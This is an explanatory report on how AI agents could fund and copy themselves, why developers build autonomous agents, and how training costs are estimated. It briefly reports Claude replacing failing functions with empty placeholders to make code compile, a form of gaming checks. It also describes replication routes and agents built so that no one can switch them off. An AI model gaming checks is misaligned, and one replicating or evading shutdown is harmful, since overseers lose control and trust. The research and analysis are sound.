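# Self-sufficient and self-replicating AI systems: why developers might build them, and what each new instance costs

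## What it means for an AI system to sustain and copy itself

A self-sufficient AI system obtains and keeps the computing power, money and access it needs to run, without human help. A self-replicating AI system makes another working system like itself that can also copy itself. Almost every AI system in use today does neither. A company pays for the computers, people decide how many copies should run, and the system stops when the company stops paying. How much of this work an AI system could take over depends a good deal on what counts as "another AI", because making one can require a very large computation or only a copy of an existing file.

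### One model, from file to agent

Qwen3.6-27B, a language model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2026, is a convenient example because anyone can inspect most of its parts. The "27B" stands for 27 billion parameters, the numbers that determine what the model produces from a given input. The file that holds these numbers is called the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "weights" more strictly, for one kind of parameter, the strengths of the connections in a neural network, but people in the field use the word for the whole file. The file does nothing until a computer runs a program that reads it.

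The model's parameters come from a training run. Software shows the model a stretch of text, checks how well it predicted what came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. The run repeats this over an enormous body of data. After further training on particular tasks, the run ends and the parameters stop changing.

Running the finished model is called inference. A program loads the weights into the memory of suitable chips and calculates the output one word or part of a word at a time. Engineers measure the work of both training and inference in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The developer pays for a training run once, but somebody has to pay for inference for as long as the model is in use.

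An instance is one running copy of a model. Many instances can run from the same weights, each with its own instructions and record of the work so far, so two instances of Qwen3.6-27B may be doing quite different jobs at the same time.

A model on its own only turns input into output. To rent a server or edit a file, it needs an agent harness, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, built four early agents from language models and tools. Their harness first sends the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a list of available actions. The model writes out some reasoning and names its next action. The harness carries out that action, by running a command, opening a web page or handing part of the job to a second agent, adds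 the result to the text the model reads next, and repeats the cycle. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves "harness" for the loop and uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions, but many writers use the two words interchangeably.

A model and its harness can come from different makers. Alibaba Cloud's announcement of *Qwen3.6-27B* (2026) includes instructions for running the model inside Claude Code, a harness made by Anthropic.

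Qwen3.6-27B is an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and modify its weights. Mirai, for example, has published a compressed version. The weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's machines, and customers send requests to the model over the internet. Alibaba also offers Qwen3.6-27B as a hosted model, while Anthropic's Claude models are available only in hosted form. A provider can cut off a customer's access to a hosted model by closing their account, but a developer cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

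### Four ways to get another AI

The table uses these terms to describe what "making another AI" might involve. The maker could be a person or an AI system.

| Way of making it | What the maker copies | What the new AI needs, and from whom | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start another instance on the same machines | Nothing leaves the machines; the new instance runs from weights already there | Spare computing capacity, from whoever controls the machines | Small |
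| Copy the weights to new machines | The weights, the harness and the instructions | Suitable chips, storage and power, from whoever controls the new machines | Small for the copying; running the copy costs more, for as long as it runs |
| Copy only an agent's instruction files | The harness, instructions and settings, perhaps with stored memory and passwords | An ordinary server from a hosting company, and inference from the provider of a hosted model | Small to set up, then a charge for each use of the model |
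| Train a new model | No weights; perhaps training code, data or an older model's output | Data, expertise and a great many chips, from a developer or its backers | Large |

The gap between training and the other three matters most for who can afford a new AI. Fine-tuning, which trains existing weights a little further, and distillation, which trains a "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher", fall in between. Both avoid much of the work of training from scratch, but they need a model that somebody else has already paid to train.

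An agent can copy itself by copying only its instruction files, without the model's weights. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reproduces by renting another server, sending its code and configuration there, and paying outside services for the model's inference. These files are tiny compared with a weights file, and the server needs no special chips. This may be the only way for an agent that runs on a hosted model to replicate on its own initiative, since, as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) notes, such a model cannot transfer its own weights. However, every copy made this way stops working if the provider stops serving it, unless the harness can switch to another provider's model. If it does switch, it is debatable whether the result is still a copy of the same system.

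### Self-replication

An AI system self-replicates when it brings about a copy of itself that can do the same. A cloud company that starts a thousand instances of Qwen3.6-27B has replicated the model, but this is not self-replication because the company made the copies. Weights on a disk with no program to run them don't qualify as a self-replicating copy, and neither does a running model with no harness through which to act, because neither can copy itself. Air and colleagues therefore count three things that an agent has to transfer: the weights, the harness and the prompts, meaning the instructions that start the agent.

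*From Text to Life* (2024), a survey of the links between language models and artificial life, makes a further distinction between a system that copies itself, as a computer virus does, and one that only repeats some of its outputs, as when a chatbot's turn of phrase spreads across social networks. This section concerns only systems that copy themselves. The survey also counts agents that start "siblings" to share out a task as an early form of self-replication. That reading is generous, because a sibling runs on machines the operator has already provided and often ends with the task. Such agents show how little effort a new instance takes, but they are weak evidence of whether a system could spread.

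In lectures given in 1949 and published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce itself. A machine seems to need a complete description of whatever it builds, so a machine that builds itself would need a description containing a description of itself, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this regress with a design that has three components and a tape describing only those components. The builder, A, reads the description of a machine and assembles that machine from loose parts. The copier, B, duplicates a description without acting on it. The controller, C, has B copy the tape, has A build from one of the copies, then attaches the other copy to the finished machine and releases it. If φ(X) is the description of X, the machine (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) produces another (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C). *From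 Idea to Reality*, a history of such designs, singles out this use of the description for both building and copying as the fundamental step. The machine still depends on its surroundings, since von Neumann assumed a practically unlimited supply of parts floating around it and set aside the question of energy. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that living things are dependent too, since a virus uses the machinery of its host and humans need amino acids that their bodies cannot make. Even a replicator that built its own surroundings would need materials and a place to build them.

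The scheme carries over to AI fairly directly, with the weights file as the tape. A computer first copies the bytes to a new machine without running them, and an inference program there then loads the same bytes and runs them as a model. A language model normally cannot read its own weights, so it copies them through the harness, which has access to the files. The chips, electricity, network and inference program are the loose parts, and Qwen3.6-27B made none of them.

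Copying a file exactly may not count as self-reproduction. Von Neumann raised a similar doubt about crystals, which grow more of themselves but which nobody wants to call self-reproducing. He suggested that self-reproduction should include the ability to pass on changes. Model weights meet this criterion, because any change made by fine-tuning appears in every later copy. But plain copying never introduces changes of its own, so Hintze holds that a model that multiplies by copying its file replicates but does not evolve.

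### Self-sufficiency

If every replicator depends on an environment, then self-sufficiency means obtaining what one needs without a sponsor, rather than needing nothing from outside. A bakery, for example, buys its flour and electricity but still supports itself as long as its customers cover the bills.

Qu and colleagues apply much the same test to AI agents. An agent funds itself when its expected revenue at least equals its operating cost, which includes inference, servers, outside tools, transaction fees and failed attempts. It must also be able to hold and spend the money, for example through a cryptocurrency wallet, which anyone with the key can use without a bank account in a person's name. Even an agent with enough money to cover its costs stops if the hosting company switches off its server or closes the account it depends on.

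That agent, which covers its costs but is tied to one host, is self-sufficient but does not replicate. It fits the second of four levels described by Qu and colleagues. Agents at the third level also replicate, and those at the fourth can also revise their own methods as conditions change. This order makes sense for an agent that has to pay for its copies, but replication does not require self-sufficiency. A computer virus replicates without earning anything. So do the small models in Hintze's experiments, each of which writes the program that trains its offspring, inside a closed environment that supplies all the computing they need.

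A system that could only fund itself or only copy itself would be easier to stop than one that could do both. Shutting down a single host can end a self-funding agent that has no copies. A system with many copies but no income lasts only as long as somebody pays for the machines or fails to notice that it is using them. If a system had both abilities, the loss of one host would leave other copies running, and their income could pay for replacements.

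### Autonomous replication and adaptation

The best-known name for the combination is autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. By the definition that Kinniment and colleagues gave in 2023, an AI system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

- make money, for instance by freelance work or by cybercrime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
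- install its own weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise that a strategy is failing and adopt a different one.

"To the extent" makes this a matter of degree, though a system must have some measure of all four abilities. The definition does not require the system to steal its own weights or escape from its developer, as many readers would expect. Kinniment and colleagues left this out deliberately, so that the threshold would still be useful for judging risk after a leak or theft, when the weights are already outside the developer's control. They worry that, beyond the threshold, copies outside human control could spend money on more copies, on better harnesses and perhaps on training more capable successors. Tests of the original system would then no longer set an upper limit on what its descendants could do.

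Bengio and colleagues define ARA less strictly, as the ability to create or maintain copies or variants of oneself in various circumstances, with no mention of money. An agent that copies itself around a laboratory's servers at the laboratory's expense has at least some of that ability but falls well short of the 2023 definition. Definitions also differ on the instruction-file route. Read literally, the 2023 definition excludes any agent that relies on a hosted model, even one that starts many copies that pay for themselves, because such an agent never installs its own weights anywhere, whereas Qu and colleagues would count it. A statement that a system "has" or "lacks" ARA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition its author had in mind.

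### Capability and propensity

All of these definitions concern what a system can do, not whether it tends to do it. For replication, Air and colleagues distinguish capability, which is whether a system can succeed if it tries, from propensity, which is whether it seeks to replicate at all.

Kinniment and colleagues' tests show that evidence of a model's capability may reveal little about its propensity. The models had learned in training to refuse unethical requests, and sometimes refused parts of their tasks. A human overseer then replaced a sentence such as "I cannot complete this task" with one announcing a plan, and let the model continue from there. In one task, which asked the agent to obtain a student's password by a deceptive email, the agent refused ten times, in about 6% of its actions. Replacing refusals is reasonable when measuring capability, since someone who stole the weights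 could train the refusals away. But the same runs provide almost no evidence about propensity, because the overseers removed the refusals that would have been informative. Conversely, a model might try to copy itself unprompted and fail when it first needed a password, which would reveal a propensity but very little capability.

Capability depends on both the model and its harness, so one agent's failure on a test does not show what the same model could do in a better harness. A weak propensity to self-replicate is only partly reassuring, because a person can tell the system to replicate. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of this research, finds that the evidence on both capability and propensity is scattered and unevenly evaluated. Bengio and colleagues add a third condition, the deployment environment. Even an agent that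 is able and inclined to copy itself needs a network connection, permission to run programs and somewhere to put the copy.

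## Why developers pursue autonomy and replication

Developers have several reasons to build AI systems that work without people, and fewer to build systems that copy themselves. Developers have stated some of these reasons in interviews, company filings and accounts of their own projects. Others are inferred from what a company stands to gain and deserve more caution, because companies do not act on every incentive an outsider can see.

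### Saving labour

The most obvious reason to let an AI system work unattended is that people's time is expensive. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the marketing of agent products and found that vendors often promoted them as a way to get more tasks done faster.

A project from May 2026 illustrates the possible savings. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew it well would have needed about a year. Instances of Anthropic's Claude did it in 11 days, with up to about 64 running at once. For each file, one instance translated the code, two others checked the translation for faults, and another applied the corrections.

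The work cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or $55,000 for each engineer-year it replaced, which is well below what an American software engineer usually costs an employer. The comparison leaves out Sumner's own time and treats the gain as wages saved, although Sumner says the team would never have attempted the rewrite without AI. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and the three-engineer figure is a personal estimate. Bun was also unusually suitable for an AI rewrite, because its existing tests made more than a million checks on whether the new code behaved like the old.

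Sumner supervised the work, spending most of the 11 days watching the output and changing the instructions when something went wrong. Early on, some instances ran commands that interfered with one another's unsaved work. Later, when told to get the code to compile, Claude replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. The finished version introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed. The project is therefore good evidence that one person can supervise a great deal of AI labour, but weaker evidence that AI can do such work unsupervised.

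### Spreading the cost of a model

A second incentive is that the average cost per instance falls as a developer runs more of them. The developer pays once to make a model, then pays much less to run each instance. Let F be the cost of making the model, N the total number of years its instances run (two instances running for a year count as two), and c the cost of running one instance for a year. The average cost of an instance-year is then F/N + c. The table uses invented figures of $100 million for F and $10,000 for c.

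| Instance-years (N) | Share of the cost of making the model | Running cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $110,000 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 100,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

The average cost falls by 90% from the top row to the bottom, although running an instance costs the same in every row. Once the model exists, any customer who pays more than $10,000 a year for an instance helps to recover the original $100 million. Film studios and drug companies similarly face a large cost before the first sale and a small one for each sale after it.

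This is an inference from the structure of the costs, not a reason any developer has given for wanting more instances. Sales have grown, though. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold when he wrote in 2026. The companies can also spend the added revenue on more computing power, which they can use to make better models and sell more.

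The argument only justifies adding instances that somebody pays for. An idle instance still lowers the average by increasing N, but it costs the developer another $10,000 and earns nothing. The incentive is also weaker for an open-weight model, because other people can run their own instances without paying the developer.

### Speeding up AI research

AI developers are also their own customers, and a company whose models help to build the next ones could pull ahead of its competitors.

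The most detailed outside evidence that this is happening comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

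METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

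When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do.

A faster pace isn't necessarily due to AI, since a company can also hire more people or buy more chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. Its tentative guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If these contributions simply add up, Anthropic would have worked at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of twice. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the result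 may not carry over to messier work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out that qualification and described AI development as twice as fast as a year earlier.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, the redactions are some evidence of the motive, because a company is unlikely to hide its methods from competitors unless it thinks they are valuable.

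Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold that is met when AI progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In a filing in early November 2026, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) quoted the filing and argued from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it.

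This gives Anthropic a strong reason to hand more of its research over to models, including training and testing other models. None of this involves a model copying itself, and people at the company still decide which models to train and how many instances to run.

### Agents that no one can switch off

Companies that sell AI generally want to be able to stop it, but a smaller group of developers wants AI that they cannot stop. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) examines why, using interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with thirteen people who had experience of deploying "decentralised" agents. It also analyses ten recorded talks and panels, most of them from a 2025 conference on AI and the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

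These agents typically run inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or change. The agent keeps the secret key to its cryptocurrency wallet there. Whoever launched the agent therefore cannot take its money or secretly alter its decisions, and may have no way to turn it off.

The main motive that Hu and colleagues found was distrust of other people. One interviewee said that AIs "are not going to trick people like humans do". Another pointed out that if no human has the key, investors need not fear a founder selling off the agent's holdings. Several disliked the power that large companies hold over ordinary AI services, and saw an agent that no single party could edit as a remedy. Another motive was saving labour, since an agent can carry out an organisation's policy overnight without waking anyone to approve a payment.

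The study is good evidence of what advocates say, but it cannot show how common their views are. The researchers found interviewees by writing to known developers and following up referrals, and most of those they reached build or fund this technology. Developers also have a financial incentive that the interviewees had less reason to stress. Many of these agents come with a tradable token, and the tokens' total market value reached $10 billion by December 2024. A developer who sincerely distrusts human managers and one who hopes to profit from a token might build similar agents and describe them in the same words.

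Most existing agents fall well short of full autonomy. One interviewee said that the models usually run on ordinary centralised services, and another that most agents would fail if they lost access to data or to a hosted model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a wallet does not free an agent from whoever controls its servers or its model. Fully autonomous designs are rare even in the research literature, where *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) finds that most work concerns agents that advise people or act within fixed permissions.

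Public registers overstate the number of working agents as well. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a system for registering agents' identities on several blockchains, the shared public ledgers that cryptocurrencies run on. Most registered identities never became active. On Ethereum, 53% lacked even a link to a description of the agent.

### Places that nobody can staff

Developers have practical reasons to pursue both autonomy and replication in space. Radio signals take little more than a second to reach the Moon but between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a machine on Mars needs the autonomy to deal with many problems before anyone on Earth can respond. Replication could save money on transport, because any equipment that isn't made in space has to be launched from Earth on a rocket.

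In the summer of 1980, a study group convened by NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education examined what replication might offer. Its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, describes a "seed" factory of about 100 tonnes that would land on the Moon, mine the soil, and turn it into parts for more factories. If every factory built one copy a year, a single seed would become 1,024 factories in ten years without any more being sent from Earth. The designers expected the factories to still need some light but hard-to-make parts from Earth, such as electronics.

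NASA never built the factory, but the study remains the clearest example of engineers wanting self-replication because it is useful. The argument depends on the high cost of delivering another machine by ordinary means, so it applies poorly to AI models on Earth, where a company can start another instance on a rented server.

### Replication as an object of study

Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike processes in software and machines, want to understand replication itself. In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray explained that all known life descends from a common origin, so biologists have only one example from which to work out what evolution does in general. Ray wrote the program Tierra to try to create a second example.

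Thomas Ray's Tierra began with a single program of 80 instructions that copied itself in a computer's memory. The copies competed for memory and processing time, and random errors changed some of them. Before long, parasites of only 45 instructions appeared, which had lost the code for copying and reproduced by running a neighbour's. Ray could not have got this result by making the copies himself, because the experiment was about which programs would manage to reproduce. But he could confine the programs by running them only on a simulated computer inside the real one.

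Hintze's self-replicating models belong to the same tradition and also stay inside a closed environment. Spore.fun, an experiment described by Hu and colleagues, operates outside such an environment. Its agents issue tokens on a live cryptocurrency market and can "breed" new agents, and the market partly determines which survive. The experiment combines the scientific interest in evolution with the wish for agents that own their resources, and replication is itself a goal for its developers.

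### Whether self-replication pays

Even if autonomous AI is profitable, AI that multiplies by itself would not necessarily be more profitable for most companies. The fixed-cost argument is a reason to run many paid instances, which a company can start itself with a short command. Letting the instances decide when to multiply would save the company only the trouble of making that decision. The company would risk paying for copies that nobody had ordered, using chips that could have served paying customers, and being held responsible for whatever the copies did.

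Current practice fits this. Most agents are still what Qu and colleagues call delegated programs, which a user launches to pursue the user's goals. Even the Bun project followed a plan, with four groups of sixteen instances.

As a middle case, a business could reasonably let an AI agent start more instances when demand rises and shut them down when it falls, as cloud companies' software has long done with servers. This saves some labour, particularly at night. The agent decides the timing, but the business still sets the maximum and pays the bill.

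Self-replication is more clearly useful when the owner cannot easily supply another machine, when the developer wants nobody to be able to stop the system, or when the experiment is about replication itself. It could also suit a criminal who avoids paying for computers by running copies on other people's. Far fewer developers have these motives than have commercial ones.

The commercial motives may still produce much of the ability to replicate autonomously. An agent that manages a company's servers needs to rent machines and install software on them. One that does AI research needs to handle model weights and start training runs, and one that buys services needs to spend money. Together, these abilities cover much of the definition of autonomous replication and adaptation, though the company may have wanted each for an ordinary reason without ever wanting the combination.

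### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, argue that developers should stop short of full autonomy regardless of its commercial appeal. They describe five levels of agent. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level the model chooses between paths, at the third it chooses which tools to use, and at the fourth it decides whether to continue and which step to take next. At the highest level it writes new code and runs it. People give up some control with each step up.

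Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that the risks to people grow as this control passes to the system. Language models make mistakes that look correct. A reader may catch such a mistake in a program that only displays text, but an agent may use it to choose its next action, which then shapes the one after. An agent that can also write and run any code could override the limits that people have set. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a more autonomous agent can be more helpful, but they conclude that semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

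The argument depends heavily on where full autonomy begins. Agents now routinely write and run code, and the instances that rewrote Bun did so for 11 days. If that alone counts, the proposal would rule out one of the most useful things agents do. But Mitchell and colleagues also define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which is a narrower and more defensible target. Sumner imposed constraints, some of which were only instructions, such as a ban on certain commands. When tests began to exhaust the machine's resources, Sumner decided that instructions were not enough and had the operating system limit the memory and processing power they could use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

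The Bun project also suggests that a company may lose little by keeping a person in charge. Even if Sumner spent all 11 days supervising, that is about 1% of the three engineer-years in the original estimate, so removing the supervisor could have saved at most about another 1%. One project with excellent tests cannot settle the question, but it supports the view that graded autonomy, in which people widen an agent's permissions step by step and still make the important decisions, retains most of the benefit.

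Automating that last 1% may become more tempting as the models improve. If a job takes ten days of machine work and one day of human checking, the checking takes one eleventh of the total time. If the machines become ten times faster, it takes half. A company racing to finish first then has much more to gain from dropping the check, and companies are racing most obviously in AI research.

Graded autonomy appeals less to the developers whom Hu and colleagues interviewed, since many of them want to avoid building an agent that its maker can switch off. But some had looked for a compromise. One suggested giving a group of people the power to freeze an agent, so that no individual could do it alone. Another had added an automatic switch to Spore.fun: the server stops running an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks.

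## What it costs to train a new model

A company that trains a model from scratch pays for chips, electricity and researchers for months before the model earns anything, and it pays even if the model turns out badly. The $100 million training cost used in the earlier calculation of averages was invented. Real figures are hard to find because AI companies rarely publish them. Most public estimates come from outsiders, who base them on what they know about a model's size, its chips and the length of its training run.

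### Pricing a training run

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) set out one of the most thorough methods for estimating training costs in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. Most of the team works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the money, chips and data going into AI. They studied 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training computation when it came out.

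Their basic unit is the chip-hour, meaning one specialised AI chip working for one hour. A thousand chips running for a hundred hours make 100,000 chip-hours. Chip-hours are hard to price because a developer that buys chips still owns them when the run ends. Counting the whole purchase towards one model would overstate its cost, so Cottier and colleagues count only the value the hardware loses during the run. Accountants call this amortising the cost.

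They begin with the price of a chip and multiply it by about 1.64 for the rest of the server, then by 1.23 for the network that joins the servers together. A $10,000 chip therefore costs about $20,000 once it is installed. Newer chips steadily make older ones less valuable, and the model assumes that hardware keeps about 72% of its value after a year. If V is the value of one installed chip when training starts and H is the number of chip-hours, the hardware cost of the run is approximately

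V × (H / 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the chip is losing value at the start. (The loss over a full year is nearer 28%, because the rate applies to a shrinking value, but the approximation is good enough for runs that last a few months.) At this rate an installed chip worth $20,000 costs about 74 cents an hour.

Cottier and colleagues then estimate the cost of electricity by multiplying the chip-hours by the chip's rated power, the fraction of that power it typically draws, a factor for cooling and other overheads, and the local price of electricity.

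Staff costs are the least certain part of the estimate. The researchers counted the contributors listed on each model's technical paper and estimated how much of their time each had given, for how long and at what pay. For most models, they assumed a typical contributor gave about 20% of a working year, at a full-year rate of $330,000 including shares and taxes. Across the four models they analysed this way, staff made up 29–49% of the development cost, hardware 47–64% and energy 2–6%.

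The cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, depends on what is counted. The final training run cost about $40 million in energy and amortised hardware. Including experiments and other computation behind the model raises the amortised cost to about $90 million, before salaries. Buying the chips, servers and network outright would have cost about $800 million. The amortised figures are the relevant ones for an established company deciding whether a model is worth training, but a newcomer would have to pay the full purchase price unless it rented the hardware. Estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high as the amortised ones on average. Cottier and colleagues think the rental estimates overstate what large developers pay, since most own their hardware or have private deals.

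The method leaves out the cost of buildings and of obtaining training data, so it probably underestimates what a company starting from nothing would spend.

### How fast the cost has grown

The amortised cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2023 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). Cottier and colleagues projected that if the trend continued, the most expensive publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

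More recent figures point to faster growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (version of 5 November 2026) reports that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year and that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Computation has grown faster than cost because chips have improved. A dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, so spending 3.5 times as much each year buys roughly five times the computation.

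Company accounts show the same steep rise in total spending on computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* reports that Anthropic spent 3.8 times as much in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025. By the third quarter the company was spending nearly $10 billion in three months, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't measure training costs alone, but they show how much computing a leading developer can now afford.

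The price of the single most expensive run so far is much less clear. *Trends in AI* gives growth rates but not this price. The closest figure is in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in total on the final runs for the models it released from its 2024 work, including GPT-4.5. Extrapolating from GPT-4's $40 million also leaves the price uncertain, because a run in late 2026 would cost about $1 billion if costs grew 2.4-fold a year but about $4 billion if they grew 3.5-fold.

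### From parameters to dollars

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of data used to train it can roughly estimate the compute required. A training run takes about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words and parts of words) the model processes in training.

The six comes from following one parameter, w, through the processing of one token. Inside the network, w links an input x to an output y, and the computer uses it three times:

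- To produce the model's prediction, the computer multiplies x by w and adds the result to the running total for y.
- To trace the prediction's error back towards the start of the network, it multiplies the error at y by w and adds the result to the error at x.
- To work out how w itself should change, it multiplies the error at y by x and adds the result to the pending correction for w.

Each use takes one multiplication and one addition, so the total is six operations for every parameter and every token. *Scaling laws as governance clocks*, an essay on AI regulation, reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule.

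The rule leaves out some smaller parts of the computation, such as comparing each token with the others around it, which takes more work as the text gets longer. For "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N should include only the parameters in use.

A larger problem is that 6ND covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training follows, and often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the software strengthens whatever led to good attempts. Generating these attempts takes computation that 6ND leaves out. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that pre-training made up 90–99% of training computation when the European Union drafted its AI Act, but that developers now rely much more on other methods.

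For a worked example, take a model with 27 billion parameters, the size of Qwen3.6-27B, and suppose that it reads 15 trillion tokens. (The token count is an assumption, not Alibaba's figure.) Pre-training then takes

6 × 27 billion × 15 trillion = 2.43 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform at most about 989 trillion FLOP a second in the number format usual for training. Real runs fall well short of this because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. If the run achieves 30% of the maximum, each chip performs about 297 trillion FLOP a second, and the run needs 2.3 million chip-hours. A cluster of 2,048 chips would finish in about 46 days. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the chips costs $4.6 million.

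The table repeats the calculation for two larger runs. Its last column uses the ranges Denain and Wu assume for pre-training, from 35% of maximum speed at $1.50 an hour to 15% at $3.

| Size of run | Chip-hours | Rent at $2 an hour | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.43 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.3 million | $4.6 million | $2.9–14 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.4 million | $19 million | $12–56 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 94 million | $187 million | $120–560 million |

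Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. If chips ran at 10% of their maximum speed, the same number of FLOP would cost three times as much as in the middle column, so a model with a lot of post-training could cost more than an estimate based on its FLOP count.

### The final run and the research behind it

These figures cover a training run that works the first time, for a developer who already knows how to set it up. In practice, developers spend most of the money learning how to do that.

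Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that 9.6% of this went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

An estimate for one company in one year might have been a fluke, but two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, also had to disclose what they spent on computing for research when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate how much computation each released model took and convert it to dollars with the formula from the worked example.

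| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $500 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The shares for the two Chinese companies are rough estimates. MiniMax's depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because Denain and Wu could not also remove Hailuo research from the total. Z.ai's disclosed figure seems to leave out the cost of machines it owns. Still, no plausible correction would raise the final runs' share above half for either company.

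Cottier and colleagues assumed a much smaller gap, with total computation 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. They were estimating the work behind one model, largely from records of models released by 2022, while Denain and Wu counted everything a company spent on research. This difference in scope explains part of the disagreement between the estimates. The rest may be because research has become a larger part of the business since then, in which case a development cost estimated by the 2024 method would now be too low.

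Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that research and development made up most of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026, and serving customers made up less than a third.

A company following the leaders might be able to skip much of this research by reading published papers, studying how a leading model behaves, or training on that model's output. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. If followers therefore need fewer experiments, they should spend a larger share of their money on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Z.ai doesn't fit, as its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question,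 which seems right, particularly since one of the three shares depends so much on a single video model.

### The same ability for less money

The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling quickly, so more organisations may be able to train a strong model than rising costs at the frontier suggest. In December 2026, a leading developer also published figures suggesting that outsiders had overestimated how much computation its models needed.

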